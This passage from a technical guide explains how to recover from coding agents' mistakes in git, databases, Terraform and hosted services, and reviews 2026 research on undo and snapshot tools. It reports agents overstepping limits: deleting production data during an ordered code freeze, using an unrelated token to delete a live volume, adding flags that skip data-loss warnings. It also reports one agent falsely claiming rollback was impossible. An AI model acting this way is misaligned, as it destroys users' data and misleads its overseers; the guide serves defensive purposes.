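Sometimes the overwritten commits are the developer's own, for example when an agent has squashed a branch badly and then force-pushed it. The developer's clone also has a log of where the remote's branch used to be, and `git reflog show origin/main` prints it. The output of the push itself is useful too:

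```
+ 5b7d2e9...c2f41d0 main -> main (forced update)
```

The first identifier is the commit that the push overwrote. It is worth copying from the session transcript immediately, because a hosting service may still have that commit. GitHub doesn't delete commits as soon as they drop off a branch, so a user who has the identifier can usually open the old commit in the browser and create a branch from it. Commits that belonged to a pull request are often easier to find, because the pull request's page records the force-push. GitHub doesn't guarantee how long it keeps these commits, though, and other hosts have their own clean-up rules. On a plain git server, where repositories have no working tree, git doesn't keep a reflog by default, so an administrator would have to search for the commit with `git fsck`.

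Force-pushing a cleaned history doesn't reliably remove a leaked password from the host, for the same reason that lost work is often still there.

With `--force-with-lease`, a push overwrites the remote branch only if that branch still matches the developer's clone's last record of it. In the example the push would fail, because the colleague's commit arrived after the last fetch. But if an editor or the agent has run `git fetch` in the background, the record is up to date, so the check passes and the push overwrites `ship.py` even though nobody has looked at it. Adding `--force-if-includes` prevents most such overwrites by also checking that the local branch has incorporated the fetched commits. Neither option protects the developer's own commits from a bad rewrite, because the remote branch still matches the clone's record.

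Branch protection is a rule on the hosting service that can reject force-pushes and deletions on chosen branches. On a self-hosted server, setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards` to `true` has a similar effect for the whole repository. This is the stronger precaution because the agent can't get around it by choosing a different command. For example, a harness rule might miss `git push -f` or `git push origin +main`, where the plus sign alone forces the push. However, teams usually protect only the main branch, while agents mostly work on others, and an agent with an administrator's login could switch the rule off.

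### When the `.git` folder is gone

Unlike most of the commands above, deleting `.git` leaves all six files on the disk in their current versions, and the program still runs. It removes every earlier version that existed only on that machine, along with the index, the stashes, the reflog and any unpushed branches. Neither `git reflog` nor `git fsck` can help, because both read from the deleted folder.

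If there is a remote, the developer can reconnect the files to the pushed history, running this inside `shop` with the remote's address in place of `<address>`:

```
git clone --no-checkout <address> ../shop-new
mv ../shop-new/.git .git
git reset
```

The first command downloads the history without writing any project files. The second moves the history into `shop`, and the third fills the index from the last pushed commit without changing the files on disk. `git status` then shows `pay.py` as modified, and `cart.py`, `tax.py` and `notes.md` as untracked. The developer can commit `cart.py` again. This recovers everything in `shop` except the message and date of the unpushed commit. If the developer had made 40 commits since the last push, the final result would still be on disk, but the 39 steps before it would be lost.

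Running `git init` instead gives the folder an empty history, which is risky because git then works without any error. Every file in the folder is now untracked, so `git clean -fd` would delete all of them except the ignored ones. The same can happen without `git init` if a parent folder is a repository, as when a developer keeps the home directory under git. Git looks upwards until it finds a `.git` folder, and everything in `shop` may be untracked in the parent repository.

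Deleting the small `.git` file in a second worktree does little harm, because `git worktree repair`, run in the main repository, writes it again.

### Milder commands for the same jobs

Most of these losses are avoidable, because git has a safer command for nearly every purpose. For example, `git reset --keep HEAD~1` drops the last commit, as `--hard` does, but keeps uncommitted work. In `shop`, it would remove `cart.py`, which can be recovered through the reflog, and keep the edits to `pay.py`. It would also keep `tax.py`, but unstaged. If the dropped commit had also changed `pay.py`, git would stop with an error and change nothing. adamj.eu suggests giving the command a short alias, so that it is as easy to type as the `--hard` version.

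`--keep` preserves uncommitted edits, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to discard the ones an agent made. `git stash -u` works better for that. It moves tracked and untracked changes out of the folder and into a stash, which the developer can drop a few days later if nobody misses anything. `git stash push -- pay.py` does the same for a single file and can replace `git restore pay.py`.

`git reset --merge` is mainly for getting out of a merge that stopped because of conflicts. According to Git's tables, it keeps unstaged edits but discards staged ones, so in `shop` it would delete `tax.py` from the disk.

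Before `git clean`, a dry run with `-n` prints the list of files that the command would delete:

```
$ git clean -ndx
Would remove .env
Would remove dev.sqlite
Would remove notes.md
```

If the aim is only to remove build output, `git clean -fdx -e .env -e dev.sqlite` spares the two named files, though it would still delete `notes.md`. *Stashing and Cleaning* recommends `git stash --all`, which saves and then removes everything that `git clean -fdx` would delete, along with uncommitted edits. But the stash contains `.env`, so the keys are now in the object database, though an ordinary push doesn't send them. The program can't start until the developer restores `.env`. If the program has created a new `dev.sqlite` by then, git won't overwrite it with the stashed one, so the developer has to move the new file first.

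`git clean` also skips other repositories inside the folder unless the command includes `-f` twice. This protects Claude Code's worktrees under `.claude/worktrees/` unless an agent runs `git clean -ffdx`.

For a bad commit that other people already have, `git revert` is better than a reset and a force-push. It adds a new commit that reverses the bad one and leaves the existing history unchanged, so the history in other people's clones still matches. To reverse a merge, the developer has to tell git which side to keep, usually with `git revert -m 1`. According to jpaul.me, if somebody then repairs the merged branch and merges it again, git treats the original commits as already merged and brings in only the repairs, so the developer has to revert the revert before merging.

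The same writer suggests tagging the last good state before giving an agent a large task. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to a tagged commit, but the developer has to push the tag separately because `git push` doesn't send tags by default.

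## Changes outside the repository

A coding agent can also run commands that change things git doesn't store, such as a live database, a cloud server or a customer's bank account. The repository usually contains a file that describes the change, and sometimes the program that made it. Reverting a commit restores the earlier version of the file but doesn't change the outside system.

### A dropped column

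Suppose `shop` has become a live website built with Django, a Python framework for web applications, and its orders are in a PostgreSQL database at a hosting company. The orders table has a `gift_note` column, where 1,200 customers have typed a message to go with a present. The warehouse staff read the messages directly from the database, so no page of the site displays them. When the developer asks an agent to remove unused fields, the agent removes `gift_note`.

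In a Django project, a Python class describes each table. To change the table, the agent edits the class and creates a migration, a small file listing the steps that bring the database into line with it. This one, number 0007, has a single step:

```
migrations.RemoveField(model_name="order", name="gift_note")
```

The agent runs `python manage.py migrate`. Django drops the column from the PostgreSQL database and records in its own table that it has applied migration 0007. The agent commits both files, and the site works. The next day the warehouse staff ask where the messages are, and the developer runs `git revert` on the agent's commit.

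| Situation | Class in the code | Column in the database | The 1,200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | has `gift_note` | exists | in the database |
| After the migration and the commit | no `gift_note` | gone | gone |
| After `git revert` | has `gift_note` | gone | gone |
| After reversing the migration, then `git revert` | has `gift_note` | exists, but empty | gone |

The revert alone makes matters worse. Before it, the code matched the database, and the site ran without the messages. Afterwards, Django queries a missing column whenever it loads an order, so those pages fail. Running `migrate` again doesn't help, because the revert also deleted the file for migration 0007, so Django has nothing to apply or reverse.

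The developer should first run `python manage.py migrate orders 0006` to reverse the migration while its file still exists, and then revert the commit. If the commit is already reverted, reverting the revert restores the file, but the developer still has to run the command to reverse the migration.

Reversing the migration doesn't recover the messages either. According to Django's *Migration Operations*, reversing `RemoveField` adds the field back, and the operation is "reversible (apart from any data loss, which is irreversible)". The field must also allow empty values or have a default, because Django has to put something in the existing rows. Git can't restore the messages because customers typed them into the website and they were never committed to the repository.

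The word "commit" also causes confusion, because committing a file to git makes it easier to recover, while committing a change in PostgreSQL means it can no longer be rolled back. Django normally runs a PostgreSQL migration inside a transaction, so a migration that fails halfway leaves the table as it was. If the migration succeeds, its changes are already committed by the time the agent reads the output.

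The messages can be restored only from a copy of the database. Many hosting companies offer point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes and can rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment. Rewinding the live database to the day before would delete every order placed since, so it's better to rebuild the old version as a separate database and copy the column into the live one, matching rows by order number.

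The developer could also have done the removal in two steps. The first release takes `gift_note` out of the code but leaves the column in the database, which works as long as the column accepts empty values. A migration drops the column a month later. If the warehouse complains within that month, reverting the first release is enough to undo the removal, because the messages are still in the database.

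Sometimes the agent is working on the wrong database. Prisma, which makes a migration tool, links to a report in which a request about one field led to 87 tables being deleted because the project's `.env` file pointed at the production database (the live one customers use). Prisma's tool had contributed to this kind of accident because, when a warning stopped a command, the error message named the option that skips the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to complete a command is likely to add that option, just as it might add `--force` when git refuses to remove a worktree.

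### Servers described in files

Terraform is a widely used program that creates servers, networks and databases from descriptions in text files. If a developer writes in a configuration file that `shop` needs one database and two servers, `terraform apply` has the cloud provider create whatever is missing and delete whatever the file no longer lists.

Terraform uses a state file to track what already exists. The file links each entry in the configuration to a real server or database. Teams commonly commit the configuration to git but not the state file, because the state file can contain passwords and changes with every run.

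If an agent deletes a database's entry from the Terraform configuration and runs `terraform apply`, Terraform deletes the database. Reverting the commit and applying again creates a new database with the same name, size and settings, but none of the data. This method works well for servers that hold no data of their own, because the configuration in git is nearly everything the developer needs to recreate them.

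Alexey Grigorev lost a database through Terraform on 26 February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, and he describes the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He wanted to host a second website on the same Amazon cloud infrastructure as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

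Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so when the agent ran it, it began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer.

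The agent unpacked that folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it run. With the old state file in place, the command applied to the live platform and deleted its database, servers and network, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the missing state file turned up. The agent would have caused the same deletion by restoring that version of the file from git. Reverting to an earlier state file changes which real machines the next command affects, so a developer should never revert one as if it were source code.

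Grigorev doesn't say what he had in git. The Terraform configuration survived in his folder, and he used it to rebuild the servers and network fairly quickly while he waited for help. The new database was empty, and the automatic snapshots had disappeared with the old one because the deletion request covered them too. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

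He could not have known that the hidden snapshot existed, so this was partly luck. Afterwards he moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. An automated job builds a database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on it. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

### A rollback that included the data

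In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting applications in the browser, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent deleted them during a code freeze that Lemkin had ordered in eleven all-caps warnings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data.

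Git had the application's code. Replit saves checkpoints as an agent works, and according to its documentation, each checkpoint creates a git commit. The records were only in the database, so a git command could have restored the program that displayed them but not the records themselves.

The data was recovered, although the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback was impossible. SaaStr confirms the recovery but does not say how it was done. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran Replit's rollback. That account fits Replit's documentation at the time. According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback would also revert "any database changes".

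Replit could promise this because it used a second mechanism alongside git. Neon, the company that supplied the databases, described it two months before the incident. To restore a checkpoint, Replit loads the matching git commit for the files, and Neon recreates the database as it was at that moment. Neon typically keeps seven days of changes. The design restores both because, according to Neon, restoring the code alone won't bring back a working application if the data has changed.

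Lemkin hadn't realised that his application used a single database for both testing and real data. The shared database exposed the real data to the agent, and probably also explains why an ordinary rollback could recover it. Replit then gave each application separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. According to its current documentation, a checkpoint rollback never affects the production database.

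That is a sensible tradeoff, but users have to know about it. Someone who remembers the SaaStr rescue may roll back to a checkpoint and find that the live data hasn't changed. Replit now offers point-in-time recovery for production databases, with a default window of seven days, and optional daily backups. After a restore, the user can go back to an even earlier time but not forward to a later one, so choosing a time that is too early can lose good data.

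### A deletion that changed no file

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume containing the production database.

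The request didn't change any files in the repository, so `git status` would have printed the same result before and after, and there was no commit to revert. In the SaaStr and DataTalks.Club cases, a developer could at least have started from files that described what was missing.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule it had broken, which began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and named force-pushes and hard resets. A model's later explanation isn't good evidence of why it acted. But the rule covers git commands, whose damage developers can often repair, and the agent did its damage with `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, so a harness that blocks dangerous git commands wouldn't have stopped it.

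Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they seemed to be lost too. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway recovered the database a few days later. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

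Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he says Railway gave every token full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour grace period, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the grace period to those requests, so its customers can now undo this particular mistake.

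In two of the three cases, the customer depended on the hosting company's staff to find a copy the customer couldn't reach. Asking the host for help may work in an emergency, but it isn't a reliable backup plan.

### A key that someone else may have copied

Leaking a secret does damage even though nothing is missing. Suppose an agent commits `.env`, which contains the payment key, and pushes it to a public repository. The developer notices and runs `git revert` on that commit. If nobody has changed the file since, git deletes `.env` from the developer's disk, which may stop the program from starting. The key stays in the history, like any committed secret.

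Strangers may copy the key soon after the push. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, monitors public commits and emails the author when it finds a secret. Criminals can scan the same commits.

If a short interruption is unacceptable when the developer replaces the key, it's best to create a new key, give it to the program and then revoke the old one. If someone else may already be using the old key, it's safer to revoke it first and accept that payments will stop for a few minutes. The payment service's logs may show whether anyone else used the old key before it was revoked.

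Many developers don't revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the credentials the company found to be valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how agents handle keys, notes that GitGuardian's numbers are vendor-reported, but it cites earlier academic research that also found many leaked secrets still valid long after the commit.

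GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also found that about 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. SC Media reported this under the headline *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, although the comparison covered only Claude Code.

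The rate for Claude Code commits also changed a lot during the year. It peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone, and by December had fallen to 13, roughly the same as the human rate. GitGuardian points out that the fall coincided with the release of a new Claude model. The model may help explain the fall, but by then the people using the tool had changed too, since monthly Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

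For much of the year, Claude Code commits also contained about twice as many lines as other commits. Larger commits have more room for a key, so size alone could explain much of the difference. The figures also don't show who put the key in the file. Agents probably made leaks more common in 2025 partly by producing more code, and there is little sign of a higher rate per commit by the end of the year.

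GitGuardian also found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, so private repositories need checking too. Deleting one file may not remove a key from a machine. In data from an attack that collected secrets from 6,943 computers, most of them automated build machines, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same computer. Even when nothing leaks, an agent can do damage with one forgotten copy, as happened at PocketOS.

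A key can also leave the machine without a commit. When an agent opens `.env`, the harness sends the contents to the company that runs the model, and git doesn't record this.

### Compensation

Replacing a leaked key makes the copies useless but doesn't make the key secret again. Offsetting an effect this way, without restoring the earlier state, is called compensation. The term comes from 1980s database research on long transactions, where a later step has to cancel an earlier one that the database has already committed.

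`git revert` cancels an earlier commit by adding a new one that reverses its changes. This can restore files exactly, but changes outside the repository can rarely be reversed so completely. If an agent tests the checkout page of `shop` with the live payment key and charges 40 customers, the developer can refund them, but the charge and the refund will both appear on their statements, and a customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrived.

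A refund is usually enough to fix a mistaken charge, because customers care about the amount and hardly at all about their account history. But the developer has to know exactly whom the agent charged and act before the charge causes further costs. This is quick with a list of payment identifiers from the agent's session. Without one, the developer has to separate the false charges from real orders and may refund a real order by mistake.

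Replacing a leaked key is enough if nobody has used it. If somebody has already downloaded the customer list with it, a new key only prevents further downloads. Similarly, a second email can correct a wrong opening time, but it can't undo sending a customer's address to the wrong person.

For lost data, compensation means rebuilding the records from other sources. Before Railway recovered the database, Crane spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. This got the firms working again, but their records had gaps. The payment service kept billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Rebuilding works only for facts that another system also recorded. In the Django example, a customer's payment record would help to rebuild an order, but it wouldn't include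 the gift message.

Money can offset a loss without repairing it. SFist (2025) reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund, which would have been fair whether or not the records came back but wouldn't have replaced any of them.

Restoring the original database after a delay may require further repair. If a company has run for several days on an old or rebuilt database, neither copy is complete, and someone has to merge the new bookings into the recovered data.

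Harnesses offer no compensation function, so a developer who lets an agent use outside services has to plan the repair for each one beforehand. For payments, the developer can simply give the agent a test key, which charges nobody. If the agent needs a live key, the program can save each charge's identifier at the time of the charge, in a log that the agent can't delete.

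## Controlled tests of recovery with and without git

In 2026 several research groups tested undo methods on prepared projects, where they could compare the recovered state with the original. Git undid ordinary file changes well. Most failures involved state that git doesn't store, or work added after the mistake.

### Undoing an agent's commit

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. They had labelled committing to git as fully restorable because a soft reset undoes it. The command `git reset --soft HEAD~1` moves the branch back by one commit but leaves the index and files unchanged, so the committed changes are staged again.

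To check such labels, they ran six existing tools for git and SQLite through 16 scenarios, each once with plain ASCII text and once with Unicode text. They then compared the branch, the index, the files and any record of an unfinished merge with the state before the agent's action. Repeating all 32 runs from fresh copies gave the same results. One git scenario only read data and changed nothing. These are the other six:

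| Situation | Attempted undo | Result with both texts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits staged changes | soft reset | everything returns |
| The agent commits a pending merge | soft reset | branch, index and files return, but the record of the merge doesn't |
| The agent commits, then a colleague commits | soft reset by one commit | the colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays |
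| The same, with a check that the agent's commit is still the latest | none, because the check stops it | both commits stay |
| The agent unstages a file | `git add` | the staged version returns |
| The agent unstages a file that has changed since staging | `git add` | git stages the newer version instead |

Losing a pending merge is the least obvious failure. Suppose a developer is merging a `shipping` branch into `main` and has resolved the conflicts but not yet committed. Git keeps the identifier of the latest `shipping` commit in `.git/MERGE_HEAD`. When somebody commits, git uses that file to give the new commit two parents, one on each branch, and then deletes the file. A soft reset after that commit moves the branch back and leaves the merged code staged, but it doesn't recreate `MERGE_HEAD`.

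The merged code then looks as if the developer had typed it by hand. If the developer commits it, the new commit has only one parent, so `main` contains the code from `shipping` but no record of the merge. The next time somebody merges `shipping`, git may report the same conflicts again.

Waghmare and Sufi claim only that this undo is incomplete, not that the merge can't be recovered. Right after the reset, `git reset --soft ORIG_HEAD` goes back to the merge commit with both its parents. `git commit --amend` can then change the merge without dropping either parent.

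The branch lost the colleague's commit because `HEAD~1` counts back from the latest commit, whoever made it. Running `git revert` with the identifier of the agent's commit avoids this.

The last row of the table slightly understates what git can recover. The staged version was still in the object database, where `git fsck --lost-found` could have found it, but the researchers left unreferenced objects out of their comparison.

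The researchers chose scenarios to test particular claims and ran the commands themselves, without an agent making decisions. The results show that these failures can be reproduced, but not how often they happen. The paper is a preprint about the researchers' own classification, though the merge result counts against one of their labels, which makes that result easier to believe.

### Restoring a file that somebody has edited since

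In a separate study, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent's tool edit a text file, sometimes added a later edit by another writer, and then tried to remove only the agent's change. They compared three methods. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has edited the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's change.

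| Since the agent's edit | Saved copy | Saved copy, only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | original returns | original returns | original returns |
| Somebody edited another paragraph | later work lost | no undo, later work safe | agent's edit gone, later work safe |
| Somebody edited the same line | later work lost | no undo, later work safe | no undo, later work safe |

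Each result held for all four test files, which differed in characters and line endings. In a fourth scenario, the saved copy was unavailable, so the test program didn't make the agent's edit.

Git can undo changes in both ways. Suppose an agent changes the tax rate in `pay.py`, and the developer then adds a function to the same file without committing either change. `git restore pay.py` removes both changes, as restoring the saved copy did in the study. If the two changes are in separate commits, `git revert` on the agent's commit works like the three-way merge and keeps the developer's function. Besides protecting against loss, committing before and after an agent's turn therefore makes a selective undo possible.

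The same problem appeared in SQLite. If the agent had created a table and somebody had then added a row, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for that would have counted the recovery as successful.

Undoing an update to existing data was harder because the tool committed the update before returning, so SQLite's `ROLLBACK` could not undo it. The researchers had saved the old value beforehand and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked even when another row had changed since the update. If the same row had changed, the newer value stayed in place.

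All the later edits in these studies arrived one at a time. The researchers didn't test what happens when somebody saves a file while the undo is running.

### Resuming a task whose progress is in a database

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, asked what a new agent needs when it takes over from one that failed. Their task was to repair an inventory service, and progress on it depended on a SQLite database at `/var/lib/inventory/store.db`, outside the repository. They saved the state of the machine partway through the task and started new agents in three ways, five times each. Each agent could use up to 200,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

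- With a clean start from the original task, no agent succeeded.
- With a saved git diff, which restored the code changes but not the database, no agent succeeded.
- With a full snapshot of the machine, four of the five agents succeeded, using between 21,000 and 41,000 tokens.

In the failed snapshot run, the database was present, but the agent read the remaining migration without applying it, then started the server and declared the task complete.

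A commit would have done no better than the diff, because the database was outside the repository. The researchers designed the task that way, so the result shows that missing state can decide whether an agent succeeds, but not how often real projects depend on state outside the repository. On another task, `extract-elf`, the useful progress was in the code. Agents starting from a git diff or from replayed commands succeeded in all four runs, while those starting from full snapshots often ran out of tokens.

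In the main experiment, snapshots did much worse than starting again. The experiment used five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and gave each method a million tokens per run. Starting again solved the task in 17 of 25 runs, while returning to a promising snapshot and continuing from there solved it in 6.

One reason is that a snapshot preserves mistakes too. If the saved code contained a plausible but wrong solution, the next agent often kept editing around it. The next agent also had to work out what the previous one had been doing. In one case it used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000.

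Graviet works at Daytona, the company whose snapshots the paper tests, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. But the main result is unfavourable to snapshots, so the company's interest probably didn't shape it. The experiments used one inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might rebuild missing state more easily or waste less effort after a restart.

### Snapshots in a shadow repository

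Saving a whole machine is expensive, so several coding agents use git itself to take smaller snapshots. They create a shadow repository, a second git repository that covers the same project folder but keeps its database and index elsewhere. This is roughly how a tool would take a snapshot of `shop`:

```
git init --bare ~/snapshots/shop.git
git --git-dir=$HOME/snapshots/shop.git --work-tree=. add --all
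git --git-dir=$HOME/snapshots/shop.git --work-tree=. write-tree
```

The first command creates the shadow repository, and a tool runs it only once. The second copies the project's files into the repository's database. The third records the whole set of files and prints an identifier, which the tool stores with the current step of the agent's session. To undo that step, the tool looks up the identifier and writes the recorded files back to the project folder.

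None of this changes the developer's own branches, index or stash list. A snapshot after every step also saves versions the developer never staged. In `shop`, it would include the unstaged edits to `pay.py` and the untracked `notes.md`, which the project's own repository would not contain.

Whether a snapshot includes ignored files depends on the tool. The `git add --all` command above follows the project's `.gitignore`, so it would skip `.env` and `dev.sqlite`. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that copies the ignore rules from the real repository into its shadow repository. Its `/undo` command therefore can't restore ignored files. OpenDev also deletes snapshots after seven days.

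Cline takes broader snapshots. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on rolling agents back, reports that Cline's shadow repository saves the complete state of the project folder, including files that the user's repository doesn't track. Taken literally, that includes `.env` and `dev.sqlite`, but Cline may have its own list of exclusions. A user can check by having the agent change an unimportant ignored file with a shell command, then restoring the previous snapshot and seeing whether the old contents return.

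Saving ignored files puts another copy of any passwords they contain in the shadow repository. The repository also needs protection, because if it is in the developer's home directory, an agent with the developer's permissions can delete it, just as it can delete `.git`.

Some tools put the snapshots in the developer's own repository instead. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a program that links AI-written code to the prompts behind it. It saves the tracked files before and after an agent's edits as commits under `refs/tracy-local/`, where `git log` doesn't normally show them. Git's clean-up doesn't delete these commits while the references exist, so they could help recover unstaged edits. They leave out untracked files and disappear if an agent deletes `.git`.

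### What AgentRewind doesn't roll back

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent decide when to go back to an earlier point. Their program commits the project folder to a shadow repository after every model response and every tool call. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note on what it has learned. The program then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note to the conversation.

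The program can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes inside other running processes. It doesn't save `.env` or other secrets, so if the agent overwrites one, the new version stays. It also doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions, and it deletes caches and build folders instead of restoring them.

For most developers, the biggest gap is that a rewind does not restore the `.git` folder at the top of the project. Git never includes a folder of that name in a snapshot, and the researchers' program makes separate copies only of `.git` folders in subfolders. A rewind therefore restores the files but does not undo the agent's commits, rebases and resets.

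Suppose an agent in `shop` commits a bad change to `pay.py` and then rewinds to the previous step. The rewind restores the good version on disk, but the bad commit is still the latest on the branch, so `git status` shows `pay.py` as modified. If the developer or the agent then runs `git restore .` to tidy up, git puts the bad version back. It's better to check `git log` after a rewind and revert any commit that the agent meant to abandon.

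The researchers' own tests barely cover this situation. Only two of the 82 long engineering tasks in their benchmark used a project that was itself a git repository. Four had a repository in a subfolder, and 76 had none.

Within those limits, rewinding worked well. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents that carried on after a failed check completed 62.2% of the tasks, agents that restarted from the beginning with notes on earlier failures completed 78.0%, and agents that could rewind completed 87.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did worse with each method, but rewinding was still the best, at 51.2% compared with 43.1% for restarting.

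One task shows why. The agent had to repair Astropy, an astronomy library, and catalogue some image files without changing six that were broken on purpose. The agent that carried on used a wrong setting and overwrote the six files, then made new broken files that didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. The agent that could rewind made the same mistake, went back to just before it, kept the repairs and finished the task. If somebody had committed the six files to git, restoring only those would have worked too.

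When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, worse than not rewinding at all. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%. Cline users can restore either one alone. If they restore only the files, the conversation still treats the model's discarded edits as if they were in place.

These results seem to contradict Graviet and Shah, who found that fresh attempts beat resuming from snapshots. But their agents had a fixed token budget, and a simple scoring rule chose the snapshot. Zhuang and colleagues set no token limit and let the agent choose where to rewind to and carry a note back. Rewinding is probably worthwhile when the agent has a good idea of where it went wrong, and less so when the budget is tight.

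Rewinding doesn't rescue most failed runs. The researchers took 50 runs that had stopped after repeated failures and continued each one twice, once with an agent that could rewind and once with an agent that could only carry on. The agents that could rewind finished 30% of the runs, and the others finished 8%.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Snapshots restore files after an agent damages them. Zhong and colleagues, whose study of public reports appears earlier, built YoloFS, a filesystem that prevents an agent from changing the real files.

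They judged git insufficient for three reasons. Its rules leave out some files, often the sensitive or large ones, and allow an agent to delete or overwrite its history. It would also be slow, because covering every file an agent can reach would mean scanning all the folders, computing an identifier for each changed file and storing a copy. They also point out that git only finds changes after they have happened, while a filesystem handles each one as the program makes it.

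Speed matters less to a developer who only wants to protect one project, where scanning usually takes little time.

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the disk. If an agent runs `rm -rf shop`, YoloFS records that the folder is gone, and the agent's next command finds no such folder. The real folder is still on the disk, including `.git`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite`. If the agent edits `pay.py`, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store when the agent's program opens it for writing, and the edit goes into the copy.

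At the end of the session, the user runs `yolo review` to see every file that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. `yolo commit`, which is unrelated to git commits, applies the changes to the real disk, and `yolo abort` discards them. YoloFS rejects both commands if the agent tries to run them.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can itself go back to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the later snapshots, so the agent can return to one if going back was a mistake. To prevent leaks, YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens files in places the user hasn't approved.

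To test this, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command does hidden damage. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to carry out each task with YoloFS and did not warn it to look for damage.

| Task | Where the damage was hidden | What the command also did | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | readable script | deleted the README and backup files | undid it |
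| Deployment | readable script | deleted the source folder | accepted it |
| Data migration | readable script | emptied data files, deleted a folder | undid it |
| Build | Makefile calling a script | deleted source files | undid it |
| Installation | Makefile calling a script | reset the configuration and `.env` | accepted it |
| Formatting | Makefile calling a script | deleted documents, rewrote code | undid it |
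| Test run | chain of scripts | deleted test data | undid it |
| Packaging | chain of scripts | deleted the source code | undid it |
| Code check | compiled program | deleted source files | undid it |
| Configuration repair | compiled program | reset configuration files | accepted it |
| Optimisation | compiled program | deleted and overwrote files | undid it |

The agent corrected the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. How well the command hid the damage made little difference, since the agent caught the damage from two of the three compiled programs. It did not correct damage that looked like part of the job. For example, it noticed that the deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal deployment behaviour.

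In those three tasks the real files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the changes for review. But a person who accepts a long list of changes without noticing the reset `.env` would lose the file, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice it.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the eleventh, the optimisation task, it analysed the compiled program first and asked the user. GitHub's Copilot also failed 10, and Google's Gemini CLI failed 9 and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex asked for permission to run each command outside its sandbox, but its request didn't mention the damage, so the researchers counted this as neither a success nor a failure.

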